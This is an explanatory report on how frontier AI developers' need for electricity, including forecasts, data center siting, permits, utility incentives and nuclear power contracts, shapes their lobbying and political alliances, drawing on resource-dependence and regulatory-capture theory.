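# How the need for electricity shapes the political alliances of frontier AI developers

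## How much power frontier AI needs and who can grant or refuse it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They train and run these models in data centers full of specialized chips, the largest of which now use as much electricity as a big city. The developers get most of that electricity from utilities and power-plant owners, and they usually need approvals from local boards, state commissions and federal agencies. As a result, these software companies now have long dealings with people they could once ignore, and they lobby, bargain and form coalitions over electricity. How much the need for electricity shapes their politics, including their positions on AI safety, depends first on how much they need and who can withhold it.

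### Power, energy and the training site

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A gigawatt (GW) of power is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. A data center that drew 1 GW continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large AI sites through satellite images and permits, estimates that average use is 60 to 80% of capacity. A grid needs enough plants and wires for the hour of highest demand, so developers request connections in units of power, while national statistics mostly report energy.

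Annual energy use (TWh) and power capacity (GW) are easy to confuse. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2028 forecast for all American data centers as 325 to 580 TWh, while *Build AI in America* (Anthropic, 2025) gives it as 74 to 132 GW. The ranges agree if data centers run at half their capacity on average. "Capacity" sometimes means the power for the computing hardware alone (IT power) and sometimes the power for the whole facility, which is 20 to 50% higher because of cooling and other overhead.

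Developers use the power for training models and for running the finished models to answer questions or do tasks (inference). In training, thousands of chips work on a single calculation for days or months, close to full power. They must keep exchanging results, so none can run far ahead of the rest. Mughees and colleagues describe facilities whose demand drops from nearly full to 20–25% within seconds while the chips wait for one another, then climbs back as fast. Slow links between chips would lengthen these waits, so developers have trained the largest models mainly inside single data centers, and they look for a gigawatt in one place even when ten sites of 100 MW might be easier to find.

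Concentrating a training run at one site is more a strong preference than a physical necessity. Sevilla and Troynikov, in a report listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, sketched a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but thought developers would probably build multi-gigawatt sites first. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centers, ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 site in Memphis to its other data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*.

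Inference may need at least as much power as training, but it can be spread across a network of smaller sites, preferably close to users. It is also less flexible, because users expect prompt answers, while a training run can be paused. OpenAI wrote in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) that it was already designing systems to take training runs offline at short notice, which can help grid operators when demand is high, such as on hot afternoons.

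### The forecasts and what companies have built

In July 2025 Anthropic forecast that AI in the United States would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. It expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. Assuming a handful of American companies would train at that scale, it estimated that frontier training alone would need 20 to 25 GW. For the 50 GW total, Anthropic relied on outside projections, such as 56 GW for the United States from the analysts at SemiAnalysis and 117 GW for the world from RAND, and on the premise that the country must keep its nearly half share of the world's data center power. Anthropic published these figures in a paper in which it asked the federal government to speed up permits, so it had a reason to favor large numbers.

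Older forecasts were too low. A 2023 forecast by the equipment maker Schneider Electric, which Anthropic quotes, predicted that AI would need 14 to 19 GW worldwide in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI capacity had already reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025. It multiplied the rated power of the chips that manufacturers had sold by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other overhead. The estimate is therefore the power the chips would need if all of them ran, and some may not yet have had a building to house them.

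If the United States has half of the 30 GW, it would need to go from 15 GW to 50 GW in three years, doubling about every 21 months. This is fast but not absurd, since the record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Energy use also supports the forecast. American data centers of all kinds used about 176 TWh in 2023. The 99 AI sites that Epoch AI now covers, most of them in the United States and most opened since 2024, have 20.4 GW of facility capacity, which at normal rates of use comes to between 107 and 143 TWh a year. Adding the two is crude, because some of the sites are abroad and some are older, but the sum is already close to the bottom of Berkeley Lab's range for 2028, which is two years away. The 50 GW forecast is therefore still plausible, though Anthropic itself has become vaguer about the date. In February 2026 it wrote that the sector would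 need 50 GW "over the next several years".

Anthropic's forecasts for single sites have held up less well. In late November 2026 the largest AI data center was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with 1,246 MW of IT power, or perhaps 1.7 GW with cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that the site will reach 1,531 MW of IT power in 2027, or a little over 2 GW in total. That would match Anthropic's figure for 2027, but several companies share the site and no one has committed all of it to one training run. The largest project that Epoch tracks for 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW of IT power and about 2.7 GW in total. Epoch expects four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and even an error that large would leave Fairwater well short of Anthropic's 5 GW for 2028. If the ten-month doubling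 continued, some site would pass 5 GW during 2028, but no project that Epoch tracks is on course to do so. A 5 GW training run in 2028 would probably have to join several sites.

OpenAI's largest program is Stargate, a venture with the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* gives its goal as 10 GW for $500 billion. Axios's *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI announced five more sites and 7 GW of planned capacity over three years. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites with over 9 GW planned by 2029, of which only the one in Abilene, Texas, was running. By November, Abilene had 824 MW of IT power, which with cooling is close to the 1.2 GW that Epoch had expected there by the third quarter. Abilene was therefore roughly on schedule,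 and it provides about an eighth of Stargate's planned capacity. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but moved the extra capacity to other sites, and Microsoft took the 900 MW site next door.

### One gigawatt through the approvals

These totals could strain local grids, but not the world's electricity supply as a whole. Data centers of every kind used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and the International Energy Agency projects roughly 945 TWh in 2030, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how a cluster of data centers in West London helped use up the grid's spare capacity, and developers of some new housing heard that they might wait until 2037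 for a connection. In Ireland, data centers took 22% of national demand in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, and the regulator now requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match the power they request. Even a region with spare power may lack capacity at the substation where a developer wants to connect a campus.

The companies and regulators a developer must persuade depend on how electricity is sold in the region. Across much of the American South and West, a monopoly utility owns the power plants and wires in its territory and sells electricity to the customers there, while a state commission sets its prices and reviews its large investments. A developer there deals with one seller and one state regulator. Elsewhere, as in most of Texas and in the 13 states that PJM serves in whole or part, power plant owners compete in a wholesale market run by a grid operator. A developer can then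 choose among suppliers or contract with a particular plant, but it must still use the local utility's wires. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale sales and interstate transmission, except in most of Texas.

The table lists the main steps for a developer seeking 1 GW for a new campus. The times come from Anthropic unless another source is given.

| Step | Who can refuse or delay | Time |
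|---|---|---|
| Land | County or town zoning authorities, sometimes the state; a federal agency if the land is federal | Often several years |
| Environmental permits | Federal, state and local agencies | Years where a full federal review applies |
| Generation | The same land and environmental authorities, for the power plant; state regulators, for plants on the customer's own site | Two years or more to build a gas or geothermal plant once it has permits |
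| Transmission | State utility commissions | Over ten years on average for new projects since 2005 |
| Interconnection | The utility and the grid operator, within limits that FERC sets | Four to six years for a power plant |
| Building the data center | Suppliers of scarce equipment | Up to two years; about three for some transformers and circuit breakers. Epoch AI: 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW |

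Interconnection can proceed during construction, but the other approvals must generally come before construction begins. Anthropic concluded that a gigawatt training site meant to operate by 2028 needed its approvals by 2026, too soon for many of the procedures at their average pace. Anthropic wanted those procedures shortened, but no neutral account of the whole chain is as complete. Its interconnection figure covers power plants that want to feed the grid, while data centers that want to draw from it apply separately. The plants' queue still matters to data centers, because a utility short of supply cannot promise a gigawatt to anyone. At the end of 2025, according to Mughees and colleagues, about 1,312 GW of generation and 749 GW of storage were waiting for a connection in the United States.

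Companies have built faster than the table suggests. Work at Abilene began in the second quarter of 2024, and the site passed 1 GW about two and a half years later. But the build times in the last row cover only sites that were built, so they leave out projects that failed during zoning or studies. They also leave out any years a developer spent on those steps, because Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, or when a local permit confirms it.

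The fastest builders have bypassed parts of the chain. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), xAI took over a former Electrolux factory for the site in April 2024 and had 139 MW of IT power running by early September. Grid power took longer. In September 2025, the site's third substation looked finished but still had no visible connection to the building. On-site gas turbines can supply power in the meantime, and at least three of the seven Stargate sites will rely on them to avoid waiting for the grid. A developer that generates its own power needs less from the utility, but it needs an air permit and a gas supply, and it may face legal challenges. In Memphis, the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed against the turbine permit.

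How tightly power constrains frontier AI is debatable. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI contended in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think, and the pace at Abilene and Memphis gives this view some support. A company that can buy turbines or move to another county can get around any single refusal, though doing so takes money and time. Local authorities can still block data centers. Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a small site, has banned future ones, and the campus in Saline Township, Michigan, has met local opposition.

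### Owners and tenants

Only some frontier developers wait in these queues themselves. Google, Meta and xAI (now the AI arm of SpaceX) train models in large data centers of their own, so they depend directly on utilities and regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent data center capacity, so they depend on utilities indirectly, through the companies they rent from.

OpenAI relies on several other companies for its data centers. At Abilene, the infrastructure company Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In Saline Township, the developer is Related Digital, Oracle is to own the hardware, and the utility DTE Energy will supply all of the planned 1.4 GW. In Milam County, Texas, a SoftBank subsidiary is putting up the buildings and plans to fund most of the generation. Epoch AI also lists OpenAI as a user of Microsoft's Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin,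 and of a site in the United Arab Emirates that belongs to the Emirati company G42.

Anthropic rents data centers from many kinds of companies. Amazon owns the largest site Anthropic uses, at New Carlisle, Indiana, which had 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026. Among specialist builders, Nscale has reportedly agreed to provide 460 MW for six years, according to Kobie (2026) in *Reports*. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a 20-year lease of about 401 MW from TeraWulf in Kentucky. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows that it owns little of this capacity. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

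Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX, which competes with it through xAI's Grok models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, more than 300 MW, and Epoch AI now lists it among the users of Colossus 2 as well. The relationship may grow, since *Musk* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, put the additional capacity Anthropic wants from the company at 10 GW. That figure comes from the seller, not from Anthropic, and is about eight times the current IT power of Colossus 2.

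A developer that rents computing still depends on the utility and the zoning board. A refusal that stops the landlord also stops the tenant, which may have had no say at the hearing. By October 2026 Anthropic had contracted for 15 GW of computing, but only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of it at particular sites, according to *How AI is powered* (2026), a case study by Better Data Center Project, a group critical of the industry's use of gas. The rest still needs land and a power supply. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments as terminable or as dependent on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. The landlord can also refuse, and can act faster than any regulator, since SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their agreements on 90 days' notice.

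The division between owners and tenants is already becoming less clear. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It has also taken over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators for $3.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Stan (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. Wherever it installs the generators itself, it will need the air permits and gas supply that its landlords have arranged so far.

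## Theories of how dependence on a supplier becomes political influence

Anthropic would exchange one kind of dependence for another if it installed its own gas generators. Sociologists, economists and political scientists have studied such trade-offs since the 1960s, mostly in older industries such as cars, oil and trucking. Their theories help explain when a supplier can influence a customer's politics, when the customer can influence the supplier's, and when the two lobby together.

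### Need and alternatives

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. He argued that this power equals B's dependence on A, or Pab = Dba. B's dependence increases with how much it wants what A controls, and decreases with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. Because A usually depends on B too, each has some power over the other, and Emerson called the difference a power advantage. A utility and a developer that badly need each other can therefore both have a great deal of power, even if neither has an advantage.

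In Emerson's account, this power can extend beyond the thing the two parties exchange. He wrote that someone might draw a person into crime if that person needs their love and respect. By the same logic, a company that controls a developer's electricity could win concessions on AI safety. But Emerson also explained why people with formal authority can seldom use it so freely. A university dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the other professors support the demand, but they would side with the professor if the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car. A state utility commission would probably lose support in the same way if it demanded changes to a developer's safety policy, since its legal authority covers matters such as rates and reliability.

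Emerson identified four ways the weaker party can reduce an imbalance. A developer can get by with less electricity, find other suppliers, give its supplier more reason to value the relationship, or join with other customers so that the supplier has nobody else to sell to. It can also leave the imbalance in place and change its own values until it no longer minds meeting the supplier's demands, which Emerson called cost reduction. To outsiders, a developer that came to share a government's views this way would look much like one that had always held them.

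Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, extended Emerson's ideas into resource dependence theory. They distinguished a resource's share of an organization's costs from its criticality, meaning how well the organization could keep operating without it. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, explains that a resource can be a tiny part of the budget and still be critical. An organization is more likely to comply with a demand if it has no other source for the resource and can comply without angering someone else it depends on. The party making the demand must also be able to see whether the organization has complied. Complying encourages more demands.

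Organizations therefore try to manage their dependence. In *Resource Dependence Theory*, Davis and Cobb (2009) rank the methods by how much freedom an organization gives up. Keeping several suppliers sacrifices the least freedom, followed by joining a trade association, forming an alliance or joint venture, offering a supplier a seat on the board, and merging, which sacrifices the most.

Nienhüser judged resource dependence theory well confirmed. Davis and Cobb were more cautious, because many early studies compared whole industries and their findings may not hold for single companies. Some of those studies reported shared directors between competitors, which American law has banned since 1914, because their data grouped drug makers and paint makers in one industry. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) addressed Pfeffer's own worry that the theory had become little more than an appealing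 metaphor. Most of the evidence also concerns mergers, alliances and boards, so it supports claims about political positions only indirectly. Salancik came closer to testing such claims in 1979, when he studied how defense contractors' dependence on the government related to their responses on affirmative action for women, a demand that had little to do with weapons, much as AI safety has little to do with electricity.

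### What a delay costs

Electricity is critical to a data center but makes up a modest share of its costs. A 1 GW site that ran at full power all year would spend about $526 million on electricity at $60 per MWh. If the site earned $10 billion a year, or $27 million a day, doubling the price of power for a year would cost about as much as a 19-day delay in opening.

The $10 billion is an assumption, but Stargate's budget suggests it is reasonable. At $500 billion for 10 GW, each gigawatt costs $50 billion. To recover that in five years, a one-gigawatt site would have to bring in $10 billion a year on top of what it spends on power and staff. The figure could be lower, because buildings and substations last longer than chips. The power price could be higher. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) puts American industrial electricity at $70 to $80 per MWh.

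| Assumptions for a 1 GW site | Yearly power bill | Delay that costs as much as doubling the bill for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $60 per MWh; $10 billion a year | $526 million | 19 days |
| $70 to $80 per MWh; $10 billion a year | $613 to $701 million | 22 to 26 days |
| $60 per MWh; $5 billion a year (Stargate's cost spread over ten years) | $526 million | 38 days |
| $60 per MWh; $2 billion a year (a 20% margin on $10 billion) | $526 million | 96 days |

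The last row applies to a developer that can avoid most of its other costs during the delay, for example because it has not yet bought the chips or started paying rent. Such a developer loses only its profit. A developer with a finished building full of idle chips loses nearly all the revenue, though it may recover some later if the chips stay useful for longer.

Over 20 years, a doubled electricity price would cost a developer an extra $10.5 billion, about as much as it would lose from a one-year delay if its revenue were $10 billion a year. Later payments matter less than money now, so the developer should accept the doubled price for all 20 years to get power a year sooner. If its revenue were only $2 billion a year, it should accept the doubled price for nearly four years.

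Control over timing gives more leverage than control over price, at least while chips are ready and customers are waiting. A zoning board sets no prices, but it can cost a developer $5 billion by delaying an otherwise finished project for six months.

### Investments that cannot be moved

Leverage also changes as a project goes ahead. In the 1970s and 1980s, the economist Oliver Williamson analyzed the hold-up problem. A company can choose among many partners before it invests, but once it has built something worth much less elsewhere, its partner can demand better terms by threatening to walk away. A standard example is General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body. According to Davis and Cobb, General Motors could not easily get car bodies in volume elsewhere, and Fisher depended on General Motors as its main buyer.

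A developer can move its chips to another site, though it loses time doing so, but it cannot move a building, a cooling system or a substation. The utility also takes a risk, because it may build a power plant that lasts decades for a customer that could leave in a few years. Both therefore have reason to want a long contract before they spend much money. Without one, the developer's bargaining position is weakest when it has paid for most of the site but has no power yet. Once the site is running, a regulated utility usually cannot cut off a paying customer at will.

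Governments can exploit fixed investments as well. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the political economist Raymond Vernon described how countries offered foreign mining and oil companies generous terms, then raised taxes or took a larger share once the companies had invested. He called this the obsolescing bargain. A state that offers tax breaks to attract a data center could later withdraw them. But unlike a mine, which can produce for decades at the same site, a data center needs new chips every few years. Its owner can install the next generation elsewhere, and so should lose bargaining power more slowly than a mining company does.

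The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments depend on investors, because elected officials need jobs and growth but cannot order companies to invest. They have to offer inducements instead. Political scientists call this influence the structural power of business. It can work without lobbying or threats, because officials anticipate what companies want. For example, a governor might ease permits for data centers before any company asks. This power depends on officials believing that the investment might go elsewhere and that voters want it.

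### Why a utility wants a gigawatt customer

A monopoly utility has a particular reason to want to invest in capital such as power plants and wires. Regulators typically let it recover its operating costs and earn a set return on its capital. If it has revenue R, operating costs C and capital K, and the regulator allows a return of s, then R − C = sK. If investors require a return of only r, the utility's profit beyond what they require is (s − r)K, which grows with K as long as s is greater than r.

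With an allowed return of 9% and a required return of 7.5%, for example, $3 billion of new plants and wires would bring the utility an extra $45 million a year at first. But regulators may refuse to make customers pay for equipment that nobody needs, so the utility needs new demand to justify building, which a gigawatt customer provides. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* (2026) describes a "spend more, make more" system in an industry that has hardly grown for twenty years, which makes such a large customer especially welcome.

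*Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) shows that a regulated company whose allowed profit rises with its capital does not minimize its costs, and applies this theory to telephone and telegraph companies. Such a company may even gain by expanding into another regulated market at a loss, because the capital it uses there raises its total allowed profit. A utility could have the same reason to serve a data center below cost if it could recover the difference from households.

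It is uncertain how strongly utilities respond to this incentive. In *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return*, Rothwell and Eastman wrote that the theory was still controversial after more than two decades, and that almost all the tests had used the returns utilities actually earned rather than the returns regulators allowed. The incentive depends on the gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital. The think tank Aii points out that allowed returns on equity have fallen over the past two decades, but interest rates also fell for much of that time, so the incentive may not have weakened.

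The incentive also varies by region. A utility that owns both power plants and power lines can profit from building either. In much of PJM's territory, the local utility earns its regulated return mainly on power lines, while separate companies own the power plants and can profit from a shortage without building anything.

### When interests meet in politics

Companies can also ask the government to change the rules. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. Later writers call this regulatory capture, though Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler listed four things that industries seek: subsidies, limits on new competitors, help with related products, and price controls.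 Help with related products fits electricity best. Airlines supported airport subsidies because they needed airports, and AI developers have the same kind of interest in public support for power plants and transmission lines.

Stigler thought industries could win political favors because the people who pay for them each lose too little to fight back. If a developer shifted $500 million a year in costs to ten million households, each would pay $50 a year. Few households would lobby against a charge that small, but the developer would save nearly the entire annual power bill of a 1 GW site.

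Stigler's evidence was suggestive. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These factors explained half of the variation in weight limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His results on which occupations obtained licensing laws were weaker still. A retrospective in ProMarket argues that his most famous sentence is too strong. Stigler also recognized that regulation causes costly delays and gives powerful outsiders a say in the industry's affairs. Both should worry an AI developer that cares more about a month's delay in getting electricity than about a higher price for it.

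Companies often find allies who want the same rule for a different reason. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) illustrates this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors. Similarly, a developer that wants faster permits can join with people who want the United States to stay ahead of China, and a power plant owner that wants to block a rival's data center deal can join with people worried about their electricity bills. Susan Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly from one administration to the next. A developer might therefore change its public reason for wanting the same permits when the administration changes.

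Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that voters do not appear in Yandle's article. This is a serious gap for electricity, since nearly every household gets a bill. Stigler's argument depends on voters not noticing small costs, so it should apply less well once a campaign connects a rising bill to a nearby data center.

### Reasons to expect weak leverage

A supplier can demand only as much as it would cost the developer to go elsewhere, because the developer would leave if asked for more. If the next site would open six months later, switching would cost about $5 billion at the assumed revenue of $10 billion a year. If the developer could install gas turbines without delay and generate power at twice the grid price, switching would cost $526 million a year, or about 5% of revenue.

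Some companies plan to avoid the grid. Energy Central's *AI & Electric Rates* describes Pacifico Energy's plan for a 5 GW campus in Pecos, Texas, with its own gas plants and no connection to the Texas grid. The utility loses its leverage over such a site, but turbine makers or gas suppliers may gain some if turbines or pipeline capacity is scarce.

Electricity may also not be the scarcest input. The pace of building at Abilene and Memphis is evidence against a tight power constraint. Litowitz and colleagues offer weaker evidence. They conclude that hardware limited AI more than energy did in 2024, because the electricity used by American AI could have generated about 350 times as much text as the world's users received. But AI had already consumed that electricity, so the gap more likely comes from errors in the estimates of energy use or output.

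Governments and utilities often want the data center as well. A memo by the data center company CloudHQ cites an estimate by the California utility PG&E that each extra gigawatt of data center demand could lower customers' monthly bills by 1 to 2% in the long run. According to the memo, the chairman of Georgia's utility commission also credited large customers with helping make a base-rate freeze possible. CloudHQ has an interest in such claims, and *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, warns that costs could shift to consumers if power plants and wires lag behind data centers. Still, an official who believes a data center will lower bills has less reason to threaten to refuse it.

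These arguments apply best to counties and utilities, which compete with one another for projects, and less well to a national government. A developer can leave a county within months, but leaving the United States, where it has most of its staff and data centers, would be much harder. The federal government can also influence many sites at once through permits, grid rules and export controls. Both sides have leverage because the government needs AI investment, but the government has more ways to use its leverage.

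### What the theories predict

If time matters more to developers than price, they are likely to offer to pay more for faster connections, and to lobby harder about permits and connection queues than about rates. If they repeatedly accepted delays to fight over small differences in rates, that would count against this prediction.

AI developers' political allies are likely to differ by region. Where a monopoly utility earns a return on both power plants and power lines, it is likely to be the developer's natural ally. In the PJM electricity market, plant owners are likely to support developers that want to buy directly from a plant, while utilities that own only power lines are likely to object if the deal reduces payments for using those lines. Consumer advocates are likely to join whichever side promises lower bills. Companies that own data centers are also likely to lobby on electricity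 more than companies that rent them, because tenants can leave much of the lobbying to their landlords.

Developers would probably stay silent on an issue if it matters a great deal to a supplier or government and they care less about it than about opening a data center early. A developer waiting for federal permits might avoid criticizing federal policy on wind and solar power, and one that relies on gas turbines might avoid debates about air pollution. Silence alone is weak evidence of influence, since companies say nothing about most issues. It is stronger evidence if the same company used to speak up, or if similar companies that need less power still do.

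A supplier is likely to influence a developer's decisions about AI safety only if it cares about the subject, controls something the developer cannot soon replace, and can tell whether the developer has complied with its demands. Most utilities and counties have little reason to care about AI safety. SpaceX might care, since it is both Anthropic's landlord and its competitor. A national government is most likely to meet all three conditions, especially if the same officials handle energy permits and AI policy. Even then, the developer's staff, investors or customers may want the opposite of what the government demands.

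Agreement between a developer and a government is not enough to show such influence. Emerson thought that power could exist without being used, but he wrote that any measure of it must refer to a change in conduct that results from a demand. A developer's position should therefore change after its dependence grows or the demand arrives, and the change should be larger in the companies that most need the government's help with electricity. Other motives can produce similar positions. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) relates the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that large companies can bear costly safety rules more easily than small ones, so a large developer might support strict AI rules to hold back its rivals. If developers with very different electricity needs change their positions together, electricity is probably not the main reason.

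## What the power contracts show

If AI developers care more about getting electricity quickly than about its price, their contracts should reflect that. Frontier developers and hyperscalers (companies that own very large cloud data centers) have mostly secured dedicated power by signing decades-long contracts for the output of nuclear plants, putting data centers beside existing power plants, burning gas on site, or buying all or part of an energy company.

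The most common contract is the power purchase agreement, in which a buyer agrees to buy a plant's output on set terms for many years. Suppose the agreed price is $80 per MWh. If the market price falls to $50, the buyer pays $30 per MWh more than it would without the contract, and if the market price rises to $110, it saves $30 per MWh. The contract protects the plant owner from low prices, so the owner can borrow more easily. The owner usually still bears the risk that the plant opens late or breaks down.

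### Restarting closed reactors

Constellation Energy closed the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap natural gas. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power equal to the plant's whole output for 20 years, and Constellation began work to reopen the 835 MW reactor as the Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft will pay more than today's prices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TMI owner says Pa. nuclear plant is on track to reopen* (2026). The contract adds supply to the regional grid, but it doesn't mean Microsoft will run wires from the plant to new data centers nearby, and it doesn't give any particular data center a faster connection.

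In November 2025 the federal government lent Constellation $1 billion toward the $1.6 billion restart. Constellation can draw on the loan until September 2030 and must repay it by November 2055, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The company guarantees the loan itself, according to Energy Connects' *Constellation Gets $1 Billion Loan to Open Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant*, so taxpayers would lose money mainly if Constellation, the largest American reactor operator, failed. The government subsidizes the restart through a lower interest rate. If the federal rate is one percentage point below what private lenders would charge, Constellation saves $10 million a year on the full loan, or about $1.50 per MWh if the plant runs 90% of the time.

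Federal help with the grid connection was probably worth more. PJM had warned that Crane might not connect until 2031. In June 2026 FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to Crane from Eddystone, its gas and oil plant near Philadelphia. Constellation could also keep Eddystone open, because the Trump administration had given it special permission to run past its planned closure. At an assumed $80 per MWh, Crane would earn about $527 million a year, so a four-year delay would cost about $2.1 billion in revenue, before operating costs. The benefit may be smaller, because Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, told investors that PJM usually starts with a long timeline and then shortens it.

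Dominguez thanked President Trump and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, when the loan closed, and complained that utilities and grid operators were too slow. In *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania* (2025), Wright said the plant would help America "win the AI race". Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also supports the project. By late September 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had finished its environmental review, and Constellation expected to restart the plant in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation still needed the NRC to amend its license.

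Google has a similar deal with NextEra Energy for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The plant closed in 2020 after a storm damaged it shortly before its planned retirement. Replacing it with cheaper sources, including wind, was supposed to save customers $300 million, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). In October 2025, Google agreed to buy most of the plant's 615 MW for 25 years. Google's payments cover the cost of producing the power, and Iowa customers pay none of its fees, according to the companies' release in Blackridge Research's *NextEra Energy and Google Partner to Restart Iowa's Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant*.

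NextEra received a federal loan of up to $1.9 billion in September 2026 to restart an Iowa nuclear plant that will supply Google. The restart still needs NRC approval, and NextEra expects it around the end of 2028 or early 2029, according to The Next Web's *US closes $1.9bn loan to restart the Iowa nuclear plant powering Google*. Utility Dive asked the Department of Energy how the loan fitted a pledge to keep households from paying for data center infrastructure, but the department did not immediately reply.

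The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, counts the Crane loan as part of a government "bailout" of AI. It defines a bailout as support that prevents a company or industry from collapsing, but neither Microsoft nor Constellation was facing collapse. The Cato Institute makes a better objection, that the government should not help pay for power that would otherwise be unprofitable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists also argues that the public money should go toward addressing safety risks, because engineers designed these plants for the weather of an earlier era.

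A third restart, at Palisades in Michigan, has federal financing but no contract with a big technology company. The Biden administration approved a $1.5 billion loan for it in 2024, and the Trump administration kept paying out the money. Their willingness to finance a restart without a data center customer helps distinguish support for nuclear power from support for AI. Restarts can also run into technical problems, which is why owners want help with the risk. Palisades' owner, Holtec, began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused after a fuel assembly tilted out of position.

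### Reactors already running, and reactors not yet built

Meta's largest power contracts so far are for plants that never closed. In January 2026 it agreed to buy 2,176 MW from Vistra's Perry and Davis-Besse plants in Ohio for 20 years, plus 433 MW from uprates, or upgrades that raise a plant's output (Nuclear News, *The Meta-Vistra deal*, 2026). Perry was due to start supplying Meta in December 2026 and Davis-Besse a year later, with the last uprates arriving by 2034.

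Only 17% of that capacity is new. A new data center adds its full demand to the grid, so a contract with an existing plant can leave other customers with less spare supply unless the plant would otherwise have closed. Vistra says the contracts give it the certainty to keep the reactors open. But Perry's license runs until 2046, Nuclear Engineering International reports, and both plants were operating before Meta signed. Without Vistra's projected costs and revenue for each plant, outsiders cannot tell how much electricity would have been lost without the deal.

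The uprates are easier to attribute to the contract. Google agreed in October 2026 to support 890 MW of uprates at 11 Constellation reactors for 20 years and to buy another 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing PJM plants for 15 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). About a quarter of the combined capacity is new. Constellation expects to finish the first uprate by 2028 and says uprates avoid the connection delays that new plants face.

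Long contracts can also reduce a plant owner's need for public money. Meta's 2025 agreement with Constellation for the Clinton plant in Illinois will replace state subsidies that electricity customers pay for, starting in 2027. Talen Energy expected its contract with Amazon to minimize its reliance on federal nuclear tax credits at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. Vistra, by contrast, obtained a conditional federal loan commitment of up to $4.2 billion for its uprates and modernization in early October 2026, nine months after its own deal with Meta. It must still meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions before it gets any money, according to Morningstar's *Energy Department Makes $4.2 Billion Conditional Loan Commitment to Vistra* (2026).

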